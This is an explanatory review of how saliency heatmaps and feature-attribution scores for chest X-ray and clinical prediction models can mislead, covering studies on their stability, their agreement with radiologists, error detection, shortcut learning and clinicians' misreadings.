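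The size of the coloured patch depends on the cut-off below which the software adds no colour. If a single cell is active and its neighbours are zero, the patch is 4 cm wide with a cut-off at 20% of the maximum, 2.5 cm at 50% and 1.5 cm at 70%, and none of these widths is a measurement of the disease. The patch's position is also approximate. Each layer of the model combines neighbouring cells from the layer before, so a cell's value reflects more of the image than the square beneath it.

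Software often rescales each heatmap so that its highest value is 1. The table shows how this could change the values of three heatmap cells for X-rays from two consecutive days, if the only difference is that the model responds more strongly to an electrode on the patient's chest.

| Cell | Day 1, original value | Day 1, rescaled | Day 2, original value | Day 2, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left lung | 1.7 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 0.50 |
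| Lung just above it | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Electrode | 0.4 | 0.24 | 3.4 | 1.00 |

If the screen shows values above 0.6 in red and values from 0.3 to 0.6 in yellow, the lower lung is red on the first day and yellow on the second. The yellow area above it disappears, and the electrode turns red. The red electrode reflects a real change in how the model processed the image, which the radiologist should know about. But the fading over the lung is an artifact, since the underlying values there are the same on both days. A radiologist could easily mistake it for the pneumonia clearing.

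Rescaling also makes weak maps look strong. If every value in the table were divided by ten, the colours would stay the same, so a model that gives pneumonia a very low probability can still produce a bright red patch for it. *CheXpedition* (2020), a study of how well chest X-ray algorithms generalize to clinical settings, avoided this by scaling its maps by the predicted probability, so that maps for more probable findings looked brighter. The colour then combines the importance of the region with the probability of the disease, and a radiologist can't separate the two by eye.

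These choices matter less for comparisons between methods. Da Silva drew the edge of the highlighted region at 30% of the maximum, at 70% and at a level that an algorithm chose for each map. Higher cut-offs reduced the overlap with pathologists' outlines but didn't change the ranking of the five versions of the methods. Saporta and colleagues got similar results with two ways of choosing the cut-off. A setting can still change what a radiologist sees in one image, even if it has little effect on an average over thousands.

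Developers could remove many of these artifacts by using one colour scale for all images and showing the cells as squares. The maps would look cruder, but radiologists would see how little detail they contain.

### Early tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a model has learned. The researchers replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains the model should change completely. Grad-CAM passed this check, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) describes Guided Backpropagation as an edge detector that does not depend on the model's weights or training data. On a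 chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs and the border of the heart, so its map can look plausible.

A heatmap that stays the same when the model's weights are randomised would pass a stability test, so a useful evaluation includes a change that should alter the map as well as changes that shouldn't. Passing the randomisation check is only a minimum requirement, because it shows that the map depends on the weights but not that it highlights the regions the model relied on.

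Arun and colleagues brought this check into radiology in 2021, testing eight heatmap methods on two chest X-ray tasks, detecting pneumothorax (air around the lung) and detecting pneumonia. They also measured how similar the maps are between two separately trained networks of the same design (repeatability) and between networks of different designs (reproducibility). Repeatability matters more to a hospital whose vendor retrains a model without changing its design. Every method failed at least one of their tests. According to Elangovan and Ting, reproducibility was consistently low, and the method with the best repeatability on one network, InceptionV3, performed differently on another, DenseNet-121. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a later study of glaucoma, cites Arun and colleagues' conclusion that heatmaps need additional scrutiny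 in medical imaging.

Saporta and colleagues asked whether heatmaps mark the same places as radiologists. They tested seven methods on ten chest X-ray findings, using ensembles of 30 networks. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of three drew outlines for comparison, since radiologists also disagree with each other. One measure was overlap, also called intersection over union:

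$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area inside either outline}}$$

If a heatmap covers 40 cells and the radiologist's outline covers 20, with 15 in common, the overlap is 15 of the 45 cells covered by either, or 0.33. The other measure was the hit rate, the share of cases in which the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the reference outline. One heatmap for fluid around the lung counted as a hit even though its overlap was only 0.078.

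Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods but did worse than the radiologists. In the July 2022 preprint, its overlap was 26.6% worse on average (24.0% in the journal version) and its hit rate 29.4% worse. Overlap was significantly lower for five of the ten findings, but significantly higher for two, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation. The study scored only findings that the model had correctly detected, so missed diagnoses can't explain the gap. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) also found lower hit rates for two newer classifiers (58% and 38%) than for radiologists (89%).

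The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For example, the model detected tubes, pacemakers and other support devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hit rate was only 0.357. (AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with the finding than to one without it.) A coarse grid follows a thin tube poorly, and the team suspected that enlarging the maps was part of the problem. They could not tell how much of the gap came from the heatmap method and how much from the model, which may identify a tube from only a short piece of it.

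Disagreement with radiologists doesn't make a heatmap unfaithful, either. *MedicalPatchNet*, which proposes a classifier that scores an X-ray patch by patch, gives the example of an enlarged heart. Radiologists tend to outline the whole heart, but a heatmap typically highlights only the edges that the model uses to tell a large heart from a normal one. The two marked areas overlap poorly, even though both are reasonable. Saporta and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence against using a heatmap to find exactly where a disease is, but much weaker evidence about whether the heatmap explains the prediction.

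### The same networks at two stages of training

Elangovan and Ting measured how far heatmaps move during training. They took three networks already trained on ordinary photographs, DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, and trained them to sort chest X-rays into five groups: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They trained only the final layer for ten rounds and every layer for another ten.

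The researchers compared the maps from round 8 with those from round 19, by which time all three networks had an AUC above 0.99. They used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so that corrected mistakes would not affect the comparison. For each image, they rescaled both maps to a range of 0 to 1, kept the areas above 0.2 and calculated how much those areas overlapped. An overlap of 0.777 means about 78% of the area highlighted at either stage was highlighted at both.

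| Label | DenseNet201, LayerCAM | InceptionV3, LayerCAM | DenseNet201, Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
| Pneumonia | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
| COVID-19 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |
| Weighted average | 0.699 | 0.777 | 0.690 | 0.643 |

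On average, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 had the most stable maps under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 came last under both, with 0.519 and 0.383. A developer who tested only one method would therefore choose a different model depending on the method. Elangovan and Ting conclude that any claim that a model's explanations are stable should name the methods used and include at least two that are mathematically different.

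The reversal is weaker than the averages suggest. Switching methods changes the leader for only one of the five labels, pneumonia. The averages give rare labels more weight, so tuberculosis, with 4.2% of the test images, accounts for more than half of each average. All of InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM comes from tuberculosis. In an appendix comparison that seems to count every image equally, the lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, which the researchers classify as negligible. The size of the drop between methods is more reliable. InceptionV3's overlap for COVID-19 falls from 0.720 to 0.404 when only the method changes, while DenseNet201's figures barely change for any label.

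The experiment also measures something narrower than the stability that matters to a hospital. It compares an early version of a network, which a hospital would never install, with a later version of the same network. It doesn't measure how much the maps would differ between two complete training runs, or between two X-rays of the same patient. The two methods are closely related and both use gradients, so the results aren't direct evidence about LIME or SHAP. At this study's image size, the layer that supplies the maps has a grid of 25 cells in InceptionV3 and 49 in DenseNet201, and that difference alone could affect the overlap.

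Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that DenseNet201 is steadier because each of its layers receives the output of all earlier ones. One dataset and three networks are too little evidence to support their advice that hospitals and developers should prefer such designs.

### Disagreement in cancer pathology

In August 2026, Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* reported that the tools that explain cancer diagnoses to pathologists "cannot agree on what matters most". That claim is stronger than the findings of da Silva's study, on which the report is based.

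da Silva trained three networks to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using small square patches from microscope slides. He then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, SHAP and two versions of LIME, and measured how well each pair of methods agreed. The measure was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two highlighted areas. It ranged from 0.52 for Grad-CAM and one version of LIME to 0.71 for Grad-CAM++ and the other version. On the stricter overlap measure, these correspond to roughly 0.35 and 0.55.

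The methods partly agree. Da Silva takes the higher scores as a sign that the shared regions drove the predictions, and suggests showing pathologists the regions that at least two methods highlight. But agreement depends on how much of the image each map covers. Two unrelated maps that each highlight a random half of a patch would have a Dice coefficient of about 0.5. If two methods share a fault, their agreement is also weak evidence that the highlighted regions drove the predictions.

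The study also tested faithfulness by replacing each method's highest-ranked pixels with the image's average colour and recording how far the predicted probability fell. SHAP had the largest average drop (0.61), then Grad-CAM++ (0.57) and Grad-CAM (0.44). Grad-CAM++ matched the pathologists' outlines best, with an overlap of 0.52 on the most accurate network, against 0.46 for SHAP and 0.38 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ therefore came first on overlap and second on faithfulness, although Yesil Science concluded that developers can't have both qualities in a single tool.

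SHAP's maps varied more between patches with similar tissue, which da Silva attributes to SHAP's reference group, here 200 patches without cancer.

All of this concerns small patches, most of which a pathologist would never view alone. Other models combine thousands of patches into one result for a whole slide. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that the validity of heatmaps for these models "has barely been investigated".

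### When the map is right to change

A change in a heatmap, like a change in a feature score, may correctly reflect a change in the model. Elangovan and Ting compared only correctly classified images, but the model could still have changed, because a network can reach the same right answer in a different way. Every layer could change in the second half of training, so a faithful method should have produced somewhat different heatmaps.

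Their results make this more likely for InceptionV3. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases a model finds with how many of its positive results are correct, rose from 0.767 to 0.965 between the two stages, while DenseNet201's rose only from 0.935 to 0.941. Because InceptionV3 improved so much more, it probably also changed more internally. The low overlap under Grad-CAM++ could then be accurate, and the high overlap under LayerCAM could mean that LayerCAM missed part of the change.

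Elangovan and Ting accept that methods measure different things and that some disagreement is therefore normal. They argue that this is why one method can't establish that explanations are stable in general, and their data support this. They also argue that changing heatmaps undermine clinicians' trust even if the predictions stay correct. That may be true, but it is a poor reason to prefer a heatmap that stays the same. If an update makes a model rely on an electrode instead of the lung, clinicians are better off with a heatmap that shows the change.

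A developer can find out which kind of change has occurred by running a test like da Silva's on both versions of the model. Suppose the old version's heatmap highlights the lower left lung and the updated version's highlights the electrode. The developer covers each region in turn with a grey square and records the pneumonia score. If covering the lung lowers the score only in the old version, and covering the electrode lowers it only in the new one, the change in the heatmap reflects a real change in the model. If covering the electrode makes no difference to the new version's score, the new heatmap is probably wrong. The score may also fall because of the square itself, since an X-ray with a grey square on it is unlike the images the model was trained on. Repeating the test with a blurred patch instead helps to check for this.

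Radiologists can't do this at their workstations. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for them, says that small differences between methods are normal but large ones need investigation. An example is when one method highlights a lung mass and another highlights the edge of the image. The review warns radiologists against choosing the map that fits their intuition, as participants in Krishna and colleagues' study often did. It recommends checking the validation data, reporting the discrepancy to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and judging the image independently of both maps.

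## Whether an explanation can reveal a wrong prediction

A radiologist who can't tell why a heatmap has changed may still be able to use it as a warning. If the software labels an X-ray "pneumonia" and the heatmap's red patch lies over an electrode, she has a reason to doubt the label. The usual safety argument for heatmaps is that in cases like this, a clinician who sees that the model relied on the wrong part of the image will know its prediction is wrong.

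The argument works only if maps look wrong when predictions are wrong and look right when they are correct, and neither is guaranteed. The patient whose map highlights the electrode may really have pneumonia, since staff monitor sick patients more closely. And if a model mistakes a collapsed piece of lung for pneumonia, the map will probably highlight the collapsed piece, which is a sensible place to look for pneumonia.

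There is much better evidence that heatmaps help developers find a model's shortcuts, such as a general reliance on electrodes, than that they help radiologists catch a single wrong prediction. A radiologist has one patient and one heatmap, whereas a developer can study thousands of heatmaps, edit the X-rays and run the model again.

### A test on 303,768 decisions

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, a preprint by Aashish Chapagai, Angad Singh Gurtatta and Erik Cambria, tests at scale whether saliency maps can reveal wrong predictions, as a radiologist would need them to. The researchers trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and compares them with each other. They tested both networks on 25,554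 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, the networks decided whether each of up to 12 findings was present, which made 303,768 decisions per network.

Between 47% and 66% of the positive findings were false, depending on the network and the hospital. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 at best, against 0.888 for radiologists. This low rate doesn't show whether the maps can expose false findings, because a false finding has no outline to hit, and so the hit rate can't be used to compare correct findings with false ones.

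The researchers therefore used a measure that works for both, which they call enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution that falls on the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60% of the image and 90% of the attribution falls on it, the enrichment is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the whole image has an enrichment of 1.

They then calculated an AUC for how well enrichment separates correct findings from false ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They did the same for the model's confidence, which they measured as the distance between its score and the threshold for a positive finding.

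| Hospital | DenseNet-121, enrichment | DenseNet-121, confidence | ViT-B/16, enrichment | ViT-B/16, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.536 | 0.656 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Enrichment was close to chance in five of the six comparisons and did worse than confidence in all six. Confidence was a modest but useful guide. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's positive findings were false, compared with 42.1% in the half with the highest confidence and 50.3% in the half with the highest enrichment. At the NIH, choosing findings by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping them all.

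Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's positive findings had a suspicious map (an enrichment below 1), but at least 47% of its positive findings were false. Even if every suspicious map had belonged to a false finding, a radiologist who rejected all the findings with such maps would have caught at most about one error in 16.

A map could still help detect errors if it added information beyond the model's confidence. To test this, the researchers built an error detector from the model's confidence and how closely its answers agreed for an X-ray and its mirror image. They set the detector's weights on half of the NIH test patients, then measured how much adding enrichment changed its performance. For both networks at all three sites, the confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011.

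In Hanoi, adding enrichment, which measures how concentrated a map is on the chest, reduced the score of the detector for DenseNet-121 from 0.669 to 0.646. At the NIH, findings with concentrated maps had been false slightly more often than equally confident findings with less concentrated maps, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentration was instead a sign that a finding was correct. LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar change between the two sites, so the reversal wasn't limited to Grad-CAM. Chapagai and colleagues think much of it came from a different mix of findings, because enrichment was close to chance at identifying errors at both sites when each type of finding was considered separately. A hospital still can't predict the reversal, because it doesn't know its mix of errors in advance.

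Enrichment sometimes helped with missed findings, but only after the researchers reset the detector's weights using labelled X-rays from each hospital. The gains were 0.030 and 0.052 for the two networks at Stanford, and 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. The researchers would rather use labelled cases to reset the models' thresholds. With the thresholds chosen at the NIH, DenseNet-121 detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lung tissue at the NIH but under 1% at Stanford.

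No clinicians read these maps in the study. Enrichment measures only whether the attribution falls on the chest, so a map that highlights the wrong lung can score as well as one that highlights the correct one. A radiologist would notice the difference, and might also recognise the highlighted shadow as an old scar. The results are strong evidence against this kind of automatic check, but weaker evidence about what an expert could learn from the same map.

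### Why the map repeats the score

One reason for the poor results may be that, in networks like DenseNet-121, the map and the score come from the same numbers. A step called global average pooling replaces each of the feature maps that Grad-CAM uses with its average, and a single linear layer turns the averages into a score:

$$y = b + \sum_k w_k\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Here $y$, $A^k_{ij}$ and $Z$ mean the same as in the Grad-CAM formula. The weight $w_k$ and the constant $b$ are fixed after training, so they are the same for every patient.

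The class activation map, an older relative of Grad-CAM, uses the same weights but skips the averaging. Its value in each cell is

$$M_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

Averaging this map over all its cells, and changing the order of the two sums, gives

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}M_{ij} = \sum_k w_k\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\right) = y - b$$

The map's average is therefore the score minus a constant. In this kind of network, the gradient Grad-CAM uses is $w_k/Z$ in every cell, so its map is the class activation map divided by $Z$, with negative values set to zero.

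Suppose the map has four cells and $b$ is −1. If one cell over the lower left lung has a value of 8 and the others are 0, the average is 2 and the score is 1. A radiologist who takes the bright patch at that cell as support for the high score counts the same evidence twice. If the network has mistaken a collapsed lung for pneumonia, the 8 already reflects that mistake, and the map shows it as a bright patch in a plausible place.

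Four cells with a value of 2 would give the same score as one cell with a value of 8, so location could add information that the score lacks. In the tests, enrichment and confidence were almost unrelated for positive findings. But location revealed little about errors, because strong evidence for a false finding usually lies in the chest too. The transformer has no such pooling step, and its maps were no better at exposing errors, so the identity can't fully explain why the maps reveal little about them.

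### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Heatmaps have been more useful to developers. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. As in several published systems, the training images with COVID-19 came from one source, mostly figures in scientific papers, and those without it came from the NIH. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the sources to predict the disease. They did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

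The drop suggested a shortcut but didn't identify it. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted possible shortcuts: the markers that show the patient's left or right side, the arrows on published figures and the edges of the image.

The researchers then tested these candidates by editing X-rays. In one test, they swapped the side markers between the X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, also raised the odds.

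A test at another hospital can miss shortcuts like shoulder position. Patient positioning differed in a similar way in both datasets, so a network that relied on it would have kept some of its accuracy in Spain. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues argue that hospitals should require explainable AI before they use such models. Their experiments support the narrower claim that heatmaps are good for raising suspicions, which the team needed edited X-rays to confirm. The work also took a lot of effort. The team audited hundreds of models and classified thousands of X-rays, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*.

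A prediction can be correct even when its map exposes a shortcut. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* examined maps only for correct COVID-19 predictions. The maps highlighted the lower lungs, but some also highlighted tubes, monitor wires and annotations. A radiologist who rejected predictions because of those highlights would have been wrong each time. The same maps could still have helped a developer find shortcuts in the model.

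### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The COVID-19 researchers knew that their images came from different sources, so they had a good idea of what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help a developer without that knowledge.

Researchers deliberately built shortcuts into models. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to sort X-rays by bone age. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other children's X-rays changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. To count as clean, a network had to change its prediction less than 10% of the time. They trained other networks to rely on stripes or a blurred background.

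When the X-ray contained the tag, the heatmaps usually highlighted it, so a developer who already suspected the tag could look for it. But the maps often highlighted the tag even for networks that didn't rely on it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For bone age, the four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for networks that didn't. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut until someone removes the tag and checks whether the prediction changes. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

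A developer who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at X-rays without it. The researchers compared the maps of the two kinds of network on these images and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. This part of the evidence is less convincing, because the bone-age maps from three of the four methods did look different. Their similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. Still, a developer normally has only one of the two networks, and nothing in a map of an untagged X-ray would make anyone think of a hospital tag.

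The study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among participants who had not been warned about shortcuts, those who saw no explanation gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4 out of 5. With each of three kinds of explanation, the median was 3, so people were more doubtful but did not reject the classifier. Among participants who had been warned, only one method, TCAV, brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names in advance. The experiment did not use medical images, so it is weak evidence of how well radiologists would do.

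Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. For each of three shortcuts in simple pictures of shapes, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it. They trained another program to identify which kind of network had produced a single heatmap. On heatmaps from networks not used in its training, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

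The explanations evidently contain the information, at least for simple pictures. But the program had learned from dozens of networks with exactly the same shortcut, so someone had to know about the shortcut before training the program. The result does not show how to find a shortcut that nobody expects.

### Audits that start from a suspicion

In several newer audits, the developer first names a possible shortcut. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) look for shortcuts that people cannot see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray. They divide each image into regions, rank the regions by attribution and combine the rankings across the test set.

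They do this for three networks: the one under audit, a second trained for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex, and a third trained to predict sex. If the audited network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than expected from the balanced network, it may be using sex as a shortcut. On both chest X-rays and brain scans, the measures varied with how strongly the training data linked sex to the diagnosis. This evidence is only correlational, because two networks can rely on the same region for different reasons. The developer also has to think of sex as a possible shortcut and have every patient's sex on record.

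*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that combining saliency maps from many images can reveal shortcuts that appear in only a small fraction of the images. The images tested were not medical.

Feature scores can be used for the same kind of audit on written notes. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. SHAP gave high scores to words such as "discharge" and "dc", which suggested that the model was partly repeating plans that staff had already written down. The researchers masked such words in the training notes and retrained the model.

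The retrained model's probabilities were better calibrated, but the model didn't consistently rank patients better, and it identified fewer of the patients who went home the next day. Some of the masked words may also have reflected sound clinical judgement. The researchers masked a word only if it had a high SHAP score and matched a list of discharge terms they had drawn up beforehand, so an unexpected shortcut would have stayed in the notes.

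Developers can also test for shortcuts without heatmaps. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built *RoentMod*, an image editor that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray. They added one disease to X-rays with no reported findings and checked whether the models' scores for other diseases changed. All four existing models they tested showed signs of shortcuts. In Ark+, which had the fewest, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points.

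Part of that rise may be legitimate, because the editor sometimes added more than the researchers requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the edited images when they requested fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% when they requested other diseases. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, but they couldn't rule out changes that only a network would detect. Training a new model on both real and edited X-rays largely removed the shortcuts. However, each edited image had only one added disease, and the new model tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present.

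## How doctors and nurses misread explanations

A developer who doubts an explanation can edit the input and rerun the model, but doctors and nurses can only read what is on the screen. Even a stable explanation that describes the model correctly can lead them to a wrong conclusion. Many of these misreadings follow from how the methods calculate their results. How often clinicians make them is much less certain, because most of the evidence is clinicians' own ratings of how well they understood an explanation or how much they liked it.

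### Contributions read as causes

In one misreading, the ward nurse believes that raising her patient's blood pressure would take 18 points off the risk. The 18 points are blood pressure's share of the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average prediction, not the effect of a treatment.

Counterfactual explanations make this mistake more tempting because they describe changes to the patient that would change the prediction. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The patient would drop out of the top 5% for risk with a lower heart rate, a lower breathing rate, a higher blood pressure and less supplemental oxygen. Staff give supplemental oxygen to patients who can't breathe well enough without it, so the model has probably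 learned to associate less of it with healthier patients. Turning the oxygen down would lower the predicted risk but could kill the patient.

Hardly any clinician would make that mistake with oxygen. It is more likely with a fast heart rate, because doctors have drugs that slow the heart. But a patient who is bleeding internally may need the fast rate to keep up her blood pressure.

Van Dort and colleagues report that clinicians commonly used the listed factors to work out what they could change to improve a patient's outcome. This is the best evidence that clinicians mistake the factors for causes in practice, but it comes from interviews and focus groups, and a clinician who asks to see modifiable factors doesn't necessarily believe that each one is a cause.

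### A patient aged 43 with a score of −0.22

Other misreadings concern only the model and don't require any belief about causes. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses a model to predict whether a patient has chronic heart disease. The patient's age, 43, has a SHAP score of −0.22, which means it lowered the prediction for this patient.

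A doctor may misread a patient's SHAP score for age by assuming that age has about the same effect in similar patients. The score can depend on all the patient's other inputs. One of the paper's examples covers the 50 patients most similar to a given patient. Even among those of nearly the same age, some had positive scores for age and others had negative ones.

A developer can check for this by plotting the age scores of many patients against their ages. Most patients of about 43 have scores between −0.3 and −0.1, so the assumption is roughly right for the 43-year-old, but the doctor could not have known this from a single score.

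There is also a limit on how similar the scores can be. They add up to the prediction minus a fixed average, so if the score for each input $j$ differs by at most $\varepsilon_j$ between two patients $x$ and $x_0$, their predictions can differ by at most the sum of these amounts:

$$|f(x)-f(x_0)| \le \varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\dots+\varepsilon_d$$

If two nearly identical patients have predictions 40 points apart, their scores can't all be close.

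The plot that answers the first question can lead to another mistake. It shows a negative age score at 43 and a score of zero at 53, so the doctor may conclude that this patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were ten years older, or more generally that predicted risk rises with age. But Günther and colleagues show a case in which the age scores seem to rise with age while the patient's predicted risk falls.

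A hypothetical model with two inputs, age and angina (chest pain) during exercise, shows how this can happen. For patients without angina, it predicts a risk of 10% at age 43 and 30% at age 53. For patients with angina, it predicts 62% at 43 and 50% at 53, perhaps because the younger patients with angina in the training data were unusually ill. Half of the reference group is 43, half is 53 and nobody in it has angina, so its average prediction is 20%.

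| Patient with angina | Average prediction | Points for age | Points for angina | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 43 | 20% | −2 | +44 | 62% |
| Aged 53 | 20% | +2 | +28 | 50% |

A plot of the age scores shows only a 4-point rise between ages 43 and 53. The angina score falls by 16 points over the same range, so the predicted risk falls by 12.

The doctor's reading would be correct for an additive model, in which each input adds an amount that doesn't depend on the others:

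$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d) + \text{constant}$$

In an additive model, the plot for age shows exactly how the prediction changes with age. Günther and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect a model to be additive for all patients, but it can be nearly additive for a group of similar patients. To check, a developer can measure how much the age score varies among patients in the group who have the same age, and do the same for every other input. If this variance averages at most $\varepsilon$ for each of the $d$ inputs, an additive model can approximate the real one in that group with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$.

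That guarantee weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the scores typically vary by one percentage point, which is a variance of 0.0001. The typical error of the additive model could then be as high as 10 percentage points with 10 inputs, and as high as 31 with the 31 inputs of Stanford's deterioration model. The real error may be much smaller, but a developer would have to measure it.

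### Explanation cards

The researchers' remedy is an explanation card, which adds information about an explanation's reliability and written instructions for interpreting it. The system's suppliers have to write the card because, unlike the doctor, they can run the model as often as they like.

The card for SHAP uses a group of similar patients, defined by the ranges covered by the 50 closest to the patient. It plots their age scores with a line for the average trend. The software then changes the age of every patient in the group, leaves their other inputs alone and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines mark the largest rise and the largest fall. If these lines are close together, the doctor can use the trend as an approximate guide to how predictions change with age in this group. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning that the plot doesn't show this.

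In the invented model, ageing from 43 to 53 raises the prediction by 20 points for patients without angina and lowers it by 12 points for those with it. If the group contained both, the dotted lines would enclose the whole range from −12 to +20, and the doctor would see that the rising scores don't show even whether the prediction would go up or down.

Günther and colleagues also made a card for counterfactuals, using a loan application as the example. The applicant learns that savings of 100 Deutschmarks would be enough for approval. With the card, the applicant also learns that any larger amount would be enough, unless they open a checking account, and that changing jobs might alter the decision. These details prevent a mistake that clinicians could also make. If a counterfactual gives a blood pressure at which a patient would no longer count as high risk, a clinician may assume that an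 even higher value would also be fine, and that the answer won't change if the patient's heart rate does.

The cards are a good check on developers, because a developer who has to draw the dotted lines will find out whether the plot means anything. It is less clear whether they will help doctors, because the paper's proofs, example cards and legal analysis don't show whether a doctor reads a card correctly. A full SHAP card has a separate plot for each input, and clinicians already struggle with simpler SHAP plots. Of the five studies using SHAP that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, four reported that participants had trouble understanding its plots or scores. One participant said, "I am not a mathematician", and another complained of "too many dots in the plot".

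For a ward alert, the most useful part of a card may be a single sentence, such as "Among similar patients, a higher age can raise or lower the predicted risk." The plots could be available through a link. The card wouldn't stop anyone from mistaking a feature's contribution to the prediction for a cause, which Günther and colleagues list as a separate common misinterpretation.

### Uncoloured areas read as normal

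A heatmap for "pneumonia" on a chest X-ray marks only the evidence for pneumonia, so a broken rib or a small tumour could lie in an uncoloured area. The model may not even have a label for either of these. A hurried reader who sees a red patch over the lower left lung may still conclude that the software examined the uncoloured areas and found them normal.

The conclusion can be wrong for pneumonia too, because rescaling can hide a second infection. If the heatmap's value is 1.7 over the left lung and 0.4 over a fainter infection in the right lung, the right lung's rescaled value is 0.24. If colour starts at 0.3, the screen shows no colour there. An area can also lack colour because it counted against the diagnosis.

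Lists of factors have the same problem. A nurse who sees lactate and blood pressure on the screen may assume that the patient's breathing rate is normal, but it may have ranked third on a list that shows only the top two factors. A factor can also score zero because everyone in the reference group shares the abnormality.

These errors follow from how the displays work. A reader study could measure how often clinicians make them by including cases with a second finding outside the coloured area.

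### Plausible reasons read as proof

Clinicians often treat a sensible explanation as evidence that the prediction is right. Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive care clinicians, and 12 said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own reasoning. Van Dort and colleagues found the same preference, for both explanations and predictions, in most of the studies they reviewed.

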